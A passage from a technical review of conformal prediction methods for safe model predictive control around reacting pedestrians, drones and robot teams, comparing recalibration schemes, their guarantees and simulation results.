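The early exit in the second case is sound because larger margins can only rule plans out. If no small change could improve the plan before, and the plan still satisfies the constraints, then no small change can improve it now. The third case guarantees that the search ends, because every round that doesn't meet its condition must lower the cost by more than ε. If the starting plan has a cost of 100, the lowest possible cost is 60 and ε is 0.5, the loop can continue for at most 80 rounds.

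Discarding a plan keeps the car safe but can make it slower than necessary. In the crossing example, the car drove at 5 m/s with a margin of 1.5 m and could go 0.5 m/s faster for every 10 cm taken off the margin. With the five regions and a target of 95 percent, the slowest region requires a margin of about 1 m. Starting from a plan at 5 m/s, the inner loop would use that margin and speed up to 7.5 m/s. But that speed is in the fastest region, which requires 1.46 m, so the controller would discard the new plan and go back to 5 m/s. It would never try 6.4 m/s, even though that speed leaves a margin of 1.22 m and its region requires only 1.21 m.

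The algorithm also needs a safe plan to start from. Wang and colleagues list a "conservative" initial control sequence among its inputs, and they rely on this sequence to argue that each round improves on the last. If someone is already too close for any plan to satisfy the margins, the controller has no fallback plan. *Recursively feasible shrinking-horizon MPC in dynamic environments with conformal prediction guarantees* (2024) addresses the related problem of ensuring that a plan still exists at the next step.

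### Results at the simulated crosswalk

Wang and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 examples, used another 200,000 for calibration and did 200 test runs. The pedestrians followed a *social force model*, in which the approaching car, the person's destination and random noise act as forces on the person's movement. The car's designer does not know this model. Wang and colleagues say researchers have validated it against a large set of real data.

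They compared their controller with two others. One was the adaptive conformal method of Dixit and colleagues, with the same 15 percent tolerance and ten-step horizon. The other was an *artificial potential field*, a classic method that steers as if the goal attracted the car and obstacles repelled it. They tested all three on a simple model of the car and on one that adds wind resistance. Each table cell gives the results for one, five and nine pedestrians.

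| | Neural MPC | Adaptive conformal | Potential field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simple model (%) | 99.5 / 99.5 / 100 | 97 / 92.5 / 93.5 | 88.5 / 68 / 70 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 12.52 / 8.39 / 7.43 | 9.64 / 7.04 / 6.40 | 2.83 / 4.50 / 3.62 |
| Average solve time (ms) | 105 / 110 / 117 | 22 / 36 / 40 | below 0.1 |
| Success, with wind resistance (%) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 88.5 / 84.5 |
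| Average speed (m/s) | 12.87 / 9.28 / 8.45 | 9.86 / 7.46 / 6.90 | 2.01 / 2.43 / 2.61 |
| Average solve time (ms) | 99 / 101 / 104 | 14 / 24 / 32 | below 0.1 |

The neural MPC drove 16 to 31 percent faster than the adaptive method in all six comparisons. It also drove more smoothly. With five pedestrians and the simple model, its average acceleration was 1.34 m/s², compared with 3.03 m/s² for the adaptive method. Wang and colleagues attribute this to when each margin widens. Theirs widens as soon as the planner evaluates a risky plan, while the adaptive margin widens only after forecasts have failed, which leads to abrupt braking.

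The evidence for greater safety is weaker, because with wind resistance the adaptive method succeeded in every run too. Wind resistance slows a car at 12 m/s by only about 0.8 m/s. Yet with five pedestrians, the adaptive method failed in 15 of 200 runs without wind resistance and in none with it, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. The comparison also involves more than the margins, because Dixit and colleagues designed their method for convex problems and Wang and colleagues had to run it with a general-purpose solver.

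Replanning can prevent collisions even when coverage falls short, as it did for Rahaman and colleagues, so high success rates do not show that the margins held 85 percent of the time. Varying only L_R is a better test of the correction. With L_R set to zero, which gives ordinary conformal prediction within each region, about 3.5 percent of runs ended in a collision. Raising L_R widened the margins and lowered the collision rate to 0.3 percent. That rate is less than one collision in 200 runs, so this experiment must have used more runs than the main comparison. The experiment shows that wider margins prevented collisions in the simulator, but not that the chosen L_R bounds how fast the errors change.

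When Wang and colleagues made the regions larger, the errors at 14 to 15 m/s were mixed with the smaller and far more numerous errors at lower speeds, such as 7 to 8 m/s. The margin for fast driving shrank and collisions increased. This supports using separate margins, but it fits poorly with the theorem, under which a larger region has a larger δ and therefore a higher quantile. A single region containing every plan would have a diameter of at least 45 m/s, because each of the nine planned speeds can vary by 15 m/s. Its margin would be finite only if L_R were below about 0.003 per m/s. Since the margin in the experiment stayed finite and shrank, the theorem's correction for region size was evidently too small to offset the mixing.

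The controller should replan every 100 ms, but its average solve time was longer than that in five of the six settings. Solve times were even longer in a separate test of the early exit, averaging 189, 203 and 226 ms for one, five and nine pedestrians with the exit in use. Wang and colleagues write that the exit saved 7 to 12 percent of the computation time, but their figures give savings of 5 to 8 percent.

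They reply that about 100 ms is fast enough for a high-level planner that chooses the manoeuvre while a faster controller keeps the car on course. Many cars divide the work this way. The code is also in Python, so a faster implementation may be possible. But a car at 12.5 m/s travels 2.5 m in 200 ms. If the planner runs every 200 ms, the designer has to calibrate and test it at that rate.

### How quickly the errors change

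The correction depends on L_R, which nobody knows for real pedestrians. Wang and colleagues argue that people usually respond smoothly, for instance by gradually stepping aside for a robot in an open corridor. They suggest estimating L_R from existing data or deriving it from physical limits on how people move.

Neither is easy. A limit on walking speed bounds the size of an error, but two error distributions within the same range can still be completely different. Estimating the total variation distance from data is also hard, because two finite samples of continuous measurements almost never share a value, so the distance between them is 1 even when both come from the same distribution. The designer must first group or smooth the errors, and the estimate depends on how this is done. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be easier to estimate because it shrinks between two samples from the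 same distribution as the samples grow.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing. Suppose the predictor always forecasts that the pedestrian will wait, but the probability of crossing falls from 90 to 10 percent as the car's speed rises from 7.5 to 8.5 m/s. If crossing produces large errors and waiting produces small ones, L_R is at least 0.8 per m/s. With a tolerance of 15 percent, a region there must be narrower than 0.19 m/s.

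The designer could use the largest value of L_R everywhere, but Wang and colleagues concede that this makes planning more conservative. They prefer a separate constant for each region, though their theorem uses a single one for simplicity. Separate constants would limit the extra caution to speeds near the switch, if the designer knows where the switch occurs. Differences between people also help, because if each person switches abruptly but at a different speed, the probability across all pedestrians still changes gradually.

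A more basic assumption is that, for a given X, the errors have the same distribution whichever policy chose the speeds. This holds if the recorded car followed speeds fixed in advance, as in SPARC's data. It can fail if the recorded driver was reacting to the pedestrian, as in the 100 hypothetical encounters discussed earlier. Smaller regions don't remove the resulting bias, because it can occur even when two cars have exactly the same X.

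### Too many kinds of plan

With a ten-step horizon and one pedestrian, X contains at least twelve numbers: nine planned speeds, the car's position and the pedestrian's two coordinates. Cutting each number's range in half gives 4,096 regions, with an average of 49 calibration examples each. Cutting each range into thirds gives 531,441 regions, more than twice the number of examples.

The theorem may require much finer regions than that. If the crossing example's L_R of 0.125 per m/s applies to the nine speeds together, a region needs sides of about 0.27 m/s to keep δ at 0.10, which means 57 bands for each speed and more than 10¹⁵ regions. The planner would never use most of them, since no car alternates between 2 and 14 m/s every tenth of a second, but the rest could still far outnumber the recordings.

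The speed bands in the region-size experiment suggest that Wang and colleagues grouped plans mainly by speed, a sensible shortcut because speed is probably the difference that matters most. But a region defined this way can include situations where a pedestrian is at the kerb and others where the pedestrian is in the middle of the road, and the diameter in the theorem has to include that difference.

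Barber and colleagues mention an alternative to fixed regions, Guan's *localized conformal prediction*, which weights each calibration example by its distance from the present case. This avoids sudden jumps at the regions' boundaries but still needs enough examples near the present case.

Additional pedestrians make the problem harder. Wang and colleagues develop the theory for one pedestrian and write that it extends naturally to several, as their experiments show, despite the challenges of scale. If nine pedestrians each have a separate 85 percent margin and their errors are independent, all nine margins hold at once only 23 percent of the time. The designer would need a joint margin or a stricter tolerance for each person. A stricter tolerance leaves less room for δ and so requires smaller regions.

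### Examples and choices that are not independent

Wang and colleagues suggest taking the examples from long trajectories with a sliding window. Neighbouring ten-step windows share nine steps. A five-second crossing yields 41 windows, so 200,000 windows could come from fewer than 5,000 crossings, and one erratic pedestrian could account for many of the examples in a region. Under the ranking argument, each window counts as a separate draw, so the margin looks more reliable than it is. Keeping only one window per crossing in each region would solve this but would discard much of the data.

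The planner also uses the calibration results to choose its plan. This does little harm within one region, because the proof covers every input there, but it causes problems when the planner chooses between regions. A small margin lets the car drive faster, so the planner tends to choose regions with small margins, and some of those margins are small only because the calibration examples happened to be unusually predictable.

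Suppose that 20 regions have the same true distribution of errors, and each has 19 calibration examples, the minimum for a 95 percent target. Each margin is then the largest of 19 errors and covers 95 percent of new errors on average. But the smallest of the 20 margins covers only 83 percent on average. Subtracting 10 percentage points for a change of policy leaves 73 percent, below the promised 85 percent. With 500 examples per region, choosing the smallest margin lowers average coverage by about two percentage points instead of 12. The designer can also use Vovk's stronger guarantee for all the regions at once, which sets each margin at a higher-ranked calibration error to allow for unlucky calibration sets.

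Regions without recordings are harder to deal with. They have no calibration data, so their margin is infinite, and the planner never enters them to collect any. In a simulator, the designer can avoid this by sending the car through the crossing at any speed and collecting data in every region that matters. On a real street, the designer can instead change the policy a little at a time and adjust the margin at each stage for the expected reaction, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do.

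## Recalibrating between deployments

If a margin changes people's behaviour, the designer can recalibrate it repeatedly. In each round, the designer deploys the car with the latest margin, records how people react, and computes the next margin from those recordings. Ideally the margin changes less each time, until the recordings come from practically the same controller that will use them. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the car responds to the margin and how strongly people respond to the car.

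### When the margin settles

In the crossing example, errors ranged evenly from 0 to 0.2v metres at speed v, so a 90 percent margin is 0.18v. Suppose that with a margin of r metres the planner drives at v = 11.6 − 4r. One round then turns the margin r into

0.18(11.6 − 4r) = 2.088 − 0.72r.

If the margin is about 1.21 m, recalibrating leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, each round multiplies the margin's distance from that value by 0.72 and moves it to the other side. Starting at 0.9 m, the margin goes to 1.44, 1.05, 1.33, 1.13 and 1.27 m.

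Now suppose the planner drives at v = 13.4 − 6r. It still chooses 8 m/s at a margin of 0.9 m, but it changes speed more for a given change in margin. The factor is now 0.18 × 6 = 1.08, and the margin goes from 0.9 m to 1.44, 0.86, 1.49 and 0.81 m. A self-reproducing margin still exists, at 1.16 m, but each round moves the margin further from it.

Even the loop that settles goes through unsafe rounds first. Its 0.9 m margin covers 56 percent of people, its 1.05 m margin 71 percent and its 1.13 m margin 80 percent. The rounds in between cover nearly everyone but require slow driving. The bad rounds are acceptable in a simulator, but on a street the designer would be collecting data from pedestrians who did not get the promised protection.

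### A guarantee at the end of the loop

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, work out when such a loop converges, using ideas from performative prediction. They write one round as

T(D) = F(CP(D)),

where D is the distribution of all the agents' trajectories, CP computes the margins from it, and F gives the distribution that results when the ego system plans with those margins. To compare two distributions they use the Wasserstein distance W, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They assume two limits:

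|CP(D₁) − CP(D₂)| ≤ L_CP · W(D₁, D₂),

W(F(q₁), F(q₂)) ≤ L_MPC · |q₁ − q₂|.

Together these mean that a round multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most L_CP · L_MPC. If the product is below 1, T is a *contraction*. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one distribution D* then satisfies T(D*) = D*, and repeated rounds approach it from any starting point. At D*, recalibrating no longer changes anyone's behaviour, so the margins hold with the promised probability.

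Binny and Dixit's argument that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions looks too optimistic. Suppose 9 percent of pedestrians end up 2 m from their forecast positions and everyone else walks exactly as forecast. The 90 percent margin is then zero. If the share rises to 11 percent, the margin jumps to 2 m, although the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is only 0.04 m, so L_CP would have to be at least 50. This happens because the margin depends on the tail of the errors, while the distance averages over all of them. Even in the smooth crossing example, L_CP is 1.8, and the product of L_CP and L_MPC is 0.72 only because L_MPC is 0.4.

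To keep the margin from overshooting, they also smooth it. The next margin is a weighted average of the old one and the newly measured one,

q_next = (1 − w)q_old + w·q_measured.

With w = 0.5, the margin of the diverging car above goes from 0.9 m to 1.17 m and then to 1.16 m, where it stays. Smoothing works here because a wider margin makes the errors smaller, so the loop fails by overshooting. If a wider margin instead made the errors larger by more than the margin had grown, for instance because people lost patience with a hesitant car and cut in front of it, smoothing would only slow the drift.

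In the experiments, simulated vehicles start on a circle and head for roughly opposite points. A recurrent network forecasts their motion, and the margin for each look-ahead must cover the largest error in the whole run. One controller calibrates once, on 1,000 trajectories recorded while no vehicle used a margin. The iterated version uses the same number of trajectories, spread over four rounds, and a third version also retrains the predictor in each round. A run counts as a success if the ego vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without any collisions.

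| | No margin | Calibrated once | Iterated | Iterated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents: forecasts missed (target 15%) | – | 0.30% | 12.35% | 4.10% |
| Two agents: collisions | 43.00% | 0% | 0.50% | 1.50% |
| Two agents: success | 57.00% | 90.50% | 96.50% | 97.00% |
| Three agents: forecasts missed (target 10%) | – | 40.40% | 11.03% | 7.10% |
| Three agents: collisions | 35.17% | 2.33% | 1.00% | 0% |
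| Three agents: success | 24.50% | 88.50% | 87.50% | 97.00% |

Calibrating only once made the margin too wide with two agents and too narrow with three. In the two-agent case, only the ego vehicle used a margin, and the old recordings made it so wide that some runs ended in deadlock. In the three-agent case, every agent used a margin, and the margins failed to cover four times as many forecasts as they should have. A designer therefore can't assume that margins based on outdated data will be wide enough.

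The two-agent rounds show the same swings as the crossing example. The first calibrated margin missed 0.2 percent of forecasts and led to no collisions. The second was too small, missing 16.6 percent of forecasts, and 6.5 percent of runs ended in a collision. By the fourth round, the margin missed 12.35 percent of forecasts and 0.5 percent of runs ended in a collision. The loop had started with no margin, and 42.5 percent of those runs ended in a collision, so nobody could use this starting point outside a simulator.

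With three agents, the iterated version without retraining stopped after four rounds because its margins had almost stopped changing. When Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins began to swing again, and the swings were larger with less smoothing. They conclude that its fixed point is unstable. A contraction cannot have an unstable fixed point, so the theorem's condition must have failed in this experiment. The stopping rule did not detect this because it only compares one round's margins with the next. The second round, with 9.78 percent of forecasts missed, was better than the fourth.

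The retrained version did best overall, although the theorem does not model a predictor that changes between rounds. Even when the predictor stays the same, the guarantee applies only at the fixed point and does not limit the misses in earlier rounds. A designer who stops after four rounds has to judge from the data how close the loop is to the fixed point.

### Allowing for the next reaction in advance

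Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want the guarantee to hold in every round, so before the car switches to a new plan, they bound how far the switch could move any pedestrian and add that distance to the measured margin.

The argument compares the same person under two plans. The pedestrian's next state is

y(t+1) = f_Y(y(t), x(t), u(t), ν(t)),

where ν stands for the person's intentions, which are random but do not depend on the car. If small changes in the inputs of f_Y and of the car's own dynamics cause only proportionally small changes in the outputs, there is a constant b such that

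max over t of ‖y′(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ b‖π′ − π‖.

Here y and y′ are the person's paths under the plans π and π′, and ‖π′ − π‖ is the largest difference between the two plans' controls at any step. The nonconformity score is the person's largest forecast error over the whole run. Since the forecast stays the same, switching plans can raise that score by at most b‖π′ − π‖. So if q_j is the quantile measured under the current plan π_j, a margin of

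q_j + b‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖

is large enough for the next plan.

This is still circular, because the next plan depends on the next margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer two ways out. The *implicit* method tries candidate margins, solves the planning problem for each and takes the smallest one that covers its own change of plan. The *explicit* method assumes that the controls change by at most L_U for each metre of margin. With κ = b · L_U, it is then enough that

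r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

The constant κ says how many metres the errors can grow for each metre by which the margin changes. Solving for the smallest margin gives

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j ≤ r_j,

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q_j > r_j.

With κ = 0.25, an old margin of 2.0 m and a measured quantile of 1.0 m, the first formula gives (1.0 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2 m. Shrinking the margin by 0.8 m can add up to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 m to the errors, so the new margin has to cover 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 m. If the old margin is 1.0 m and the quantile is 1.3 m, the second formula gives 1.4 m, which is more than the quantile because widening the margin also changes the plan and may provoke a reaction.

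For the crossing car with v = 11.6 − 4r, κ is 0.8 because the most reactive person's error changes by 0.2 m for every 1 m/s change in the car's speed. With a cautious starting margin of 1.5 m, the car drives at 5.6 m/s and the measured quantile is 1.01 m. Using that quantile as the next margin would cover only 67 percent of people in the next round. The update gives 1.23 m, which covers 92 percent, and one more round brings it to 1.21 m. The margin approaches the stable value from above, and coverage never drops below 90 percent.

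The same formula also works for the diverging car, which has a κ of 1.2. Its margin goes from 1.5 m to 1.18 m, with 93 percent coverage. The published lemma still requires κ < 1 because the formula for widening the margin divides by 1 − κ.

The statistical part of the guarantee is the stronger kind, which holds for the calibration set actually drawn. With 1,000 runs, a tolerance of 10 percent and a 5 percent chance of an unlucky set, q_j is the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. But each round draws a new set, with a new 5 percent chance of an unlucky one. Over 20 rounds these chances add up to 100 percent, so the union bound gives no guarantee that all 20 margins are valid. Allowing a 0.25 percent chance per round restores 95 percent confidence over all 20 and only raises the rank to 955.

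### A simulated crossing and six drones

In the first test by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a car has five seconds to reach a goal while staying 0.8 m from a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s, and the car's presence pushes them away at up to 1 m/s. The researchers deliberately left this push out of the predictor. Both versions of the update started from the largest allowed margin and settled near 0.78 m. Coverage stayed at the 90 percent target throughout, and the objective that the controller minimizes fell.

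All three comparison methods lost coverage at some point. One recalibrated in every round but added nothing to its margin to account for the change of plan. Its coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the margin stabilised. The other two used outdated quantiles, one from the first round and one from pedestrians who did not react to the car. Their margins of about 0.54 m allowed plans with lower objective values but covered almost no pedestrians.

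Coverage collapses so completely because these pedestrians hardly differ from one another. Random motion adds only about 0.11 m of error in each direction over the whole run, and the rest of the error comes from the push, which is nearly the same for everyone. A margin slightly too small for one pedestrian is therefore too small for almost all of them. Coverage would fall more gradually in a varied crowd. The simulated reaction is also benign, since it moves the pedestrian away from the car.

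The second test put one drone among five others in the simulator QuadSwarm, with 200 calibration runs per round and κ set to 0.6. The margin shrank from 8 m to 3.82 m after one round and 1.02 m after five. A reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, coverage stayed above 90 percent, and there were no collisions.

None of the comparison methods had a collision either, and recalibrating without the allowance kept its coverage this time. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to fly among collision-averse neighbours, so a change in the ego drone's margin barely affected them. The test therefore shows that the method can shrink an excessive margin, but gives little evidence about how it performs when other agents react strongly.

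It also departs from the theory by computing a 90 percent margin for each of the five drones and using the largest, intending safety to hold for all of them simultaneously. But if each forecast may fail 10 percent of the time, the union bound guarantees only a 50 percent probability that all five hold. Using the largest error among the drones as a single score would have given the joint guarantee directly.

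### What the update has to assume

The first margin must already be safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the car is allowed to make. Among several pedestrians, this may be the worst-case margin, which leaves the car no room to drive. But only the first round depends on assuming that the margin is safe, because each later guarantee is based on data from the round before.

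The constants b and L_U are harder to justify. The general formula for b multiplies sensitivities from step to step, so b can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For the simulated crossing, the formula gives a b of about 190, assuming that the car and pedestrian never come closer than 0.8 m. A change of 0.1 m/s in the planned speed would require 19 m of extra margin, although the push in that simulation can't move anyone more than 5 m in five seconds.

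Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too conservative and propose estimating the constants from data. The designer runs the controller with a grid of margins, takes the steepest change between any two of them and accepts slightly lower confidence in the result. On a street, this would mean driving with the small margins before knowing whether they are safe. The bound also compares the same person, with the same intentions, under two plans, which requires replaying the encounter and is therefore possible only in a simulator.

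Underestimating κ removes the protection, and the designer gets no warning before the car drives. If the designer of the crossing car believed κ was 0.25 when it was really 0.8, the first update would give 1.11 m instead of 1.23 m, and coverage would fall to 77 percent. The designer could discover the error from the next round's recordings, but only after another batch of pedestrians had encountered the car.

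L_U may not exist. The proof that it exists assumes a convex planning problem with a unique solution, but keeping a distance from a pedestrian is not a convex constraint. As the margin widens, the best plan may switch abruptly from passing ahead of the pedestrian to passing behind. The implicit method handles such a jump better because it uses the actual change of plan, but it may then require a very large margin.

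Convergence requires a stricter condition than safety does. After each round, the distance to the stable margin is at most 2κ/(1 − κ) times its previous value, plus an error from the finite data. This factor is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. At the drone study's value of 0.6 the factor is 3, so the theorem does not guarantee that the margin will settle. The margin settled anyway, which is consistent with the theorem because the 1/3 threshold comes from the formula for widening the margin. While the margin only shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 for the drones.

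The plan is open-loop, so in the crossing test the car fixes its controls for five seconds, even if the pedestrian does something unexpected. Every round repeats the same encounter, with the same forecast, hundreds of times. The rule f_Y also has to stay the same from round to round. If people learn over several weeks that the car always stops, they will react differently to the same plan, and b does not account for that.

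### Controllers that use feedback

The drones did correct their course in flight, using a safety filter based on a control barrier function. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) later provided the theory for such controllers. It deals with errors in the system's model of its own motion, not with pedestrians' reactions. The same circular problem arises, because the margin changes the controls, which take the system into different states, where the model may be worse.

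As in SPARC, the barrier function h(x) may fall no faster than β(h). If the true motion can differ from the model f̂ by up to r, the condition becomes

∇h · f̂(x, u) ≥ −β(h) + ‖∇h‖ · r.

The score for a run is the largest model error along it. The two update formulas stay the same, except that b now compares two feedback rules over a region of states instead of two lists of controls. The first controller does not have to be safe, since the guarantee starts with the first update.

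An example in the paper shows how a single calibration can make a safe system unsafe. The system must keep its position x above zero. The model is ẋ = u, so a positive control should raise x, but the real system does the opposite. The calibration runs use a constant negative control, so x rises and every run is safe. But the model errors are large, and with the paper's numbers they give a margin of about 1.34. The filter then requires a control of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which is positive at every starting position and drives x below zero in every run. A larger margin would drive x down faster.

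Less contrived tests gave milder results. With a simulated pendulum, calibrating once worked well. In a maze with 17 round obstacles and a target of 90 percent, calibrating once covered 66.8 percent of runs, recalibrating without an allowance covered 87.2 percent, and the full update covered 99.8 percent. Only the full update had a valid margin, but it was much more cautious than the target required. The maze was easy enough that all three methods avoided every obstacle, with or without a valid margin.

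### Teams that share the work

In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou apply the update to a cooperative team, where every robot's margin can affect all the others. Each class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones, has its own margin. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so their errors are not independent, and the method counts each mission as one example with one score per class. If a class has five robots and the designer tolerates one failure, the score is the second-largest of their five errors.

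The new margins must jointly satisfy the same kind of inequality, with a separate sensitivity for each class. The robots choose the smallest margins that satisfy it, with a penalty for large changes. If no margins qualify, the robots return to the first set, which the method assumes is safe. The update for a single ego system has no such fallback, and its guarantee depends on the planner finding a solution.

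Six simulated drones, three built for light loads and three for heavy ones, carried a load together. The uncertainty was the difference between the force a drone commanded and the force it produced. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margins had fallen from 1.5 newtons for both classes to 0.159 for the light drones and 1.481 for the heavy ones. These margins covered 99.93 and 96.11 percent of missions, respectively, against a target of 90 percent. Using margins reduced the average worst position error from 10.5 to 7.7 cm but raised the typical error slightly, from 5.3 to 5.6 cm.

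The sensitivities in this study have a much firmer basis than any estimate for pedestrians. Cherenson and Panagou derived them from the robots' control equations and known limits on the force errors, obtaining 0.106 and 0.324. They then simulated pairs of missions with identical random events but different margins, and every measured sensitivity was below its bound. A designer can do this for robots that run the designer's own software, but it would be hard to do for people because nobody has their control equations.

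### Iterating inside the planner

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) runs the whole loop within a single planning step, so the robot never carries out the intermediate plans around real people. The robot first forecasts the crowd's motion and plans with no margin. It then simulates the crowd several times, assuming that the robot follows this plan and that the simulated people have random goals. It measures the forecast errors in those simulations, computes new margins and plans again. It repeats the simulation and replanning until the plan and margins stop changing or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The robot moves only after the loop ends, then starts over from the new situation.

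This gives the robot margins for the crowd in front of it and the plan it is considering, without a sensitivity constant or the table of regions that other plan-dependent margins need. To help the loop settle, the planner penalizes departures from the previous plan, which serves the same purpose as Binny and Dixit's smoothing.

The margins cover only the behaviour of people simulated with ORCA. If real pedestrians are less cooperative or less attentive, the prediction errors follow a different distribution, and more simulation does not correct this. A designer could compare the simulated errors with recorded ones and add an allowance for the difference, as Rahaman and colleagues do for synthetic errors. This is possible only for plans that a robot has already tried among people.

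The loop also calibrates each plan's margins on a crowd reacting to the previous plan. This matters little if the loop has converged, because the last two plans are then practically the same, but if it stopped at the limit on rounds, the final margins come from reactions to a plan the robot will not follow. The calibration examples are not independent either, because Huang and colleagues pool the errors of all the simulated people and cut each simulation into overlapping windows. They then assume that the errors are exchangeable.

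### Which rounds have a guarantee

The methods differ most in when their promise begins and in whose reactions it covers.

| | What changes with the margin | When the guarantee holds | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binny and Dixit | Other agents' behaviour | At the fixed point | A contraction |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, fixed plans | Other agents' behaviour | In every round | A safe first margin and known sensitivities |
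| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, feedback control | Errors in the system's own model | From the first update on | Known sensitivities |
| *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* | Errors of robots in the same team | In every round, for each class of robot | A safe first set of margins and known sensitivities |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulated people's behaviour | When the plan and margins have converged | A simulator that matches real people |

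Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues criticise Huang and colleagues' approach for offering safety only after convergence, which generally can't be guaranteed. The same objection applies to Binny and Dixit's approach, and it matters most when the data come from real encounters. In a simulator, a designer can run the loop until it settles, discard the unsafe rounds and deploy the result, though the main weakness is then the simulator itself. On a street, every round exposes people to risk, so the designer needs the allowance for the next reaction and a defensible value of κ.

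People can be harmed even in a valid round. With a tolerance of 10 percent and 1,000 encounters per round, about 100 people in each may move further from their forecasts than the margin allows, or about 2,000 over 20 rounds. Most would come to no harm, but a carmaker would still want a far smaller tolerance.

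## From one safe plan to a safe run

A safety margin that holds for the car's next plan still limits the risk only at each step separately. In their crosswalk simulation, Wang and colleagues tolerate a 15 percent chance of coming too close at each step, and their controller takes ten steps a second. With one pedestrian, the car averaged about 12.5 m/s, so it covered the 50 m of road in about four seconds, or 40 steps.

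The union bound adds up the 15 percent tolerances. Their sum is 90 percent after six steps and 105 percent after seven, at which point it no longer limits the probability of failure. The share of runs that are safe throughout depends on how failures at different steps are related. If failures always occurred together, 85 percent of runs would be safe. If they were independent, the share over 40 steps would be 0.85⁴⁰, or about 0.15 percent. If they fell at different steps in different runs, there might be no safe runs.

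To guarantee 85 percent for the whole crossing with the union bound, the designer must cut the tolerance to 0.15/40, or 0.375 percent per step. A finite margin then needs at least 266 recordings instead of 6. In Wang and colleagues' method, each region of plans needs that many. The regions must also be about 40 times narrower, because the correction for a change of policy must stay below the tolerance.

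### Why collisions are rarer than misses

The simulated car succeeded in 99.5 percent of runs with one pedestrian, far better than any of these figures. Most of the time, it is harmless for the pedestrian to leave the predicted region, since they may step out on the side away from the car or while the car is still 30 m away. At 12.5 m/s the car spends only 0.8 seconds within 5 m of any point on its path, so in 32 of the 40 steps a one-step forecast error of a few centimetres makes no difference. Even close to the car, a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s moves only 20 cm before the controller measures again, a tenth of the required clearance.

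Brüdigam gives similar reasons for stochastic MPC on a highway. Replanning usually prevents a violation, and the protected area around each vehicle is larger than the vehicle itself. He had to construct an emergency to show the method crashing.

The gap between 85 and 99.5 percent comes from the layout of the crossing, the spare clearance and the car's ability to revise its plan. The theorem covers none of these, and each can get worse while the theorem stays true. A real car, unlike the simulated one, needs 11 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s² from 12.5 m/s, and for much of that distance a new measurement cannot help.

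### Driving for ever

A smaller tolerance only delays the problem. Suppose every step carries a risk of at least p, whatever happened before. The probability of getting through t steps safely is at most (1 − p)^t, which tends to zero as t grows. If p is one in a million and the controller takes ten steps a second, the chance of staying safe falls to at most one half after about 19 hours of driving, and to below one in a million billion after 1,000 hours.

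A chance constraint only sets an upper limit on the risk, so it does not by itself imply that such a p exists. But there usually is one if disturbances are unbounded and keep occurring. Designers therefore tend to state guarantees for a run of fixed length, or to assume bounded disturbances, so that a careful enough plan carries no risk.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* that bounded disturbances are not strictly necessary. The probability of ever violating the constraint is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the first violation happens at that step. The sum can stay small if these probabilities shrink quickly enough. Their example is a system that settles at a safe target while the disturbances fade. If the expected squared distance from the target falls by a constant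 factor at each step, the risks form a geometric series with a finite total. This might describe a car that parks at the end of its trip, but not one that meets new pedestrians every day.

### The rest of the old plan

A safe run also requires an acceptable plan at every step. Lindemann and colleagues assume that one exists, as do Rahaman and colleagues in their closed-loop theorem. Control theorists normally prove this by reusing the plan from the previous step.

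Suppose the optimiser has found N controls that keep the car within every constraint and bring it to a *terminal set*, where a known rule can keep it safe indefinitely. The car carries out the first control. At the next step, the controller can reuse the remaining N − 1 controls and add one from the known rule. This plan may be slow or clumsy, but it satisfies every constraint and ends in the terminal set, so the new problem has at least one solution. The same argument applies at every later step.

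The remaining controls in a plan must still satisfy the constraints one step later. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) ensures this by fixing the margins before the run and starting each new plan from the state that the previous plan predicted, instead of the one the sensors measured. The remaining controls are then subject to the same constraints they already satisfied in the previous plan. If the first planning problem has a solution, so do all the later ones, and the constraints hold over the whole run with the chosen probability.

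Among pedestrians, each step brings a new forecast, which can rule out the old plan. Suppose the first forecast puts a pedestrian at 0 m along a line two seconds from now, with a prediction margin of 2 m. The required clearance adds another 2 m, so the car must stay more than 4 m away, and it plans to be at 4.2 m. One step later, the forecast for that same moment moves to 1 m and the margin shrinks to 1.5 m. The forbidden stretch now runs from −2.5 m to 4.5 m, which includes the car's planned position. If the car can't get outside that stretch in time, the controller has no plan, even though the new forecast is more precise.

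This also matters for Wang and colleagues' controller, because its solver must start from a safe plan and the natural candidate is the rest of the previous plan. Once shifted, that plan may fall into a different region of plans, with a wider margin.

### Keeping the old forecasts

In the example, the car at 4.2 m was actually safe. If both forecasts are within their margins, the pedestrian is between −2 and 2 m and also between −0.5 and 2.5 m, so they are no further along than 2 m and at least 2.2 m from the car. The controller ran out of plans only because it discarded the first forecast.

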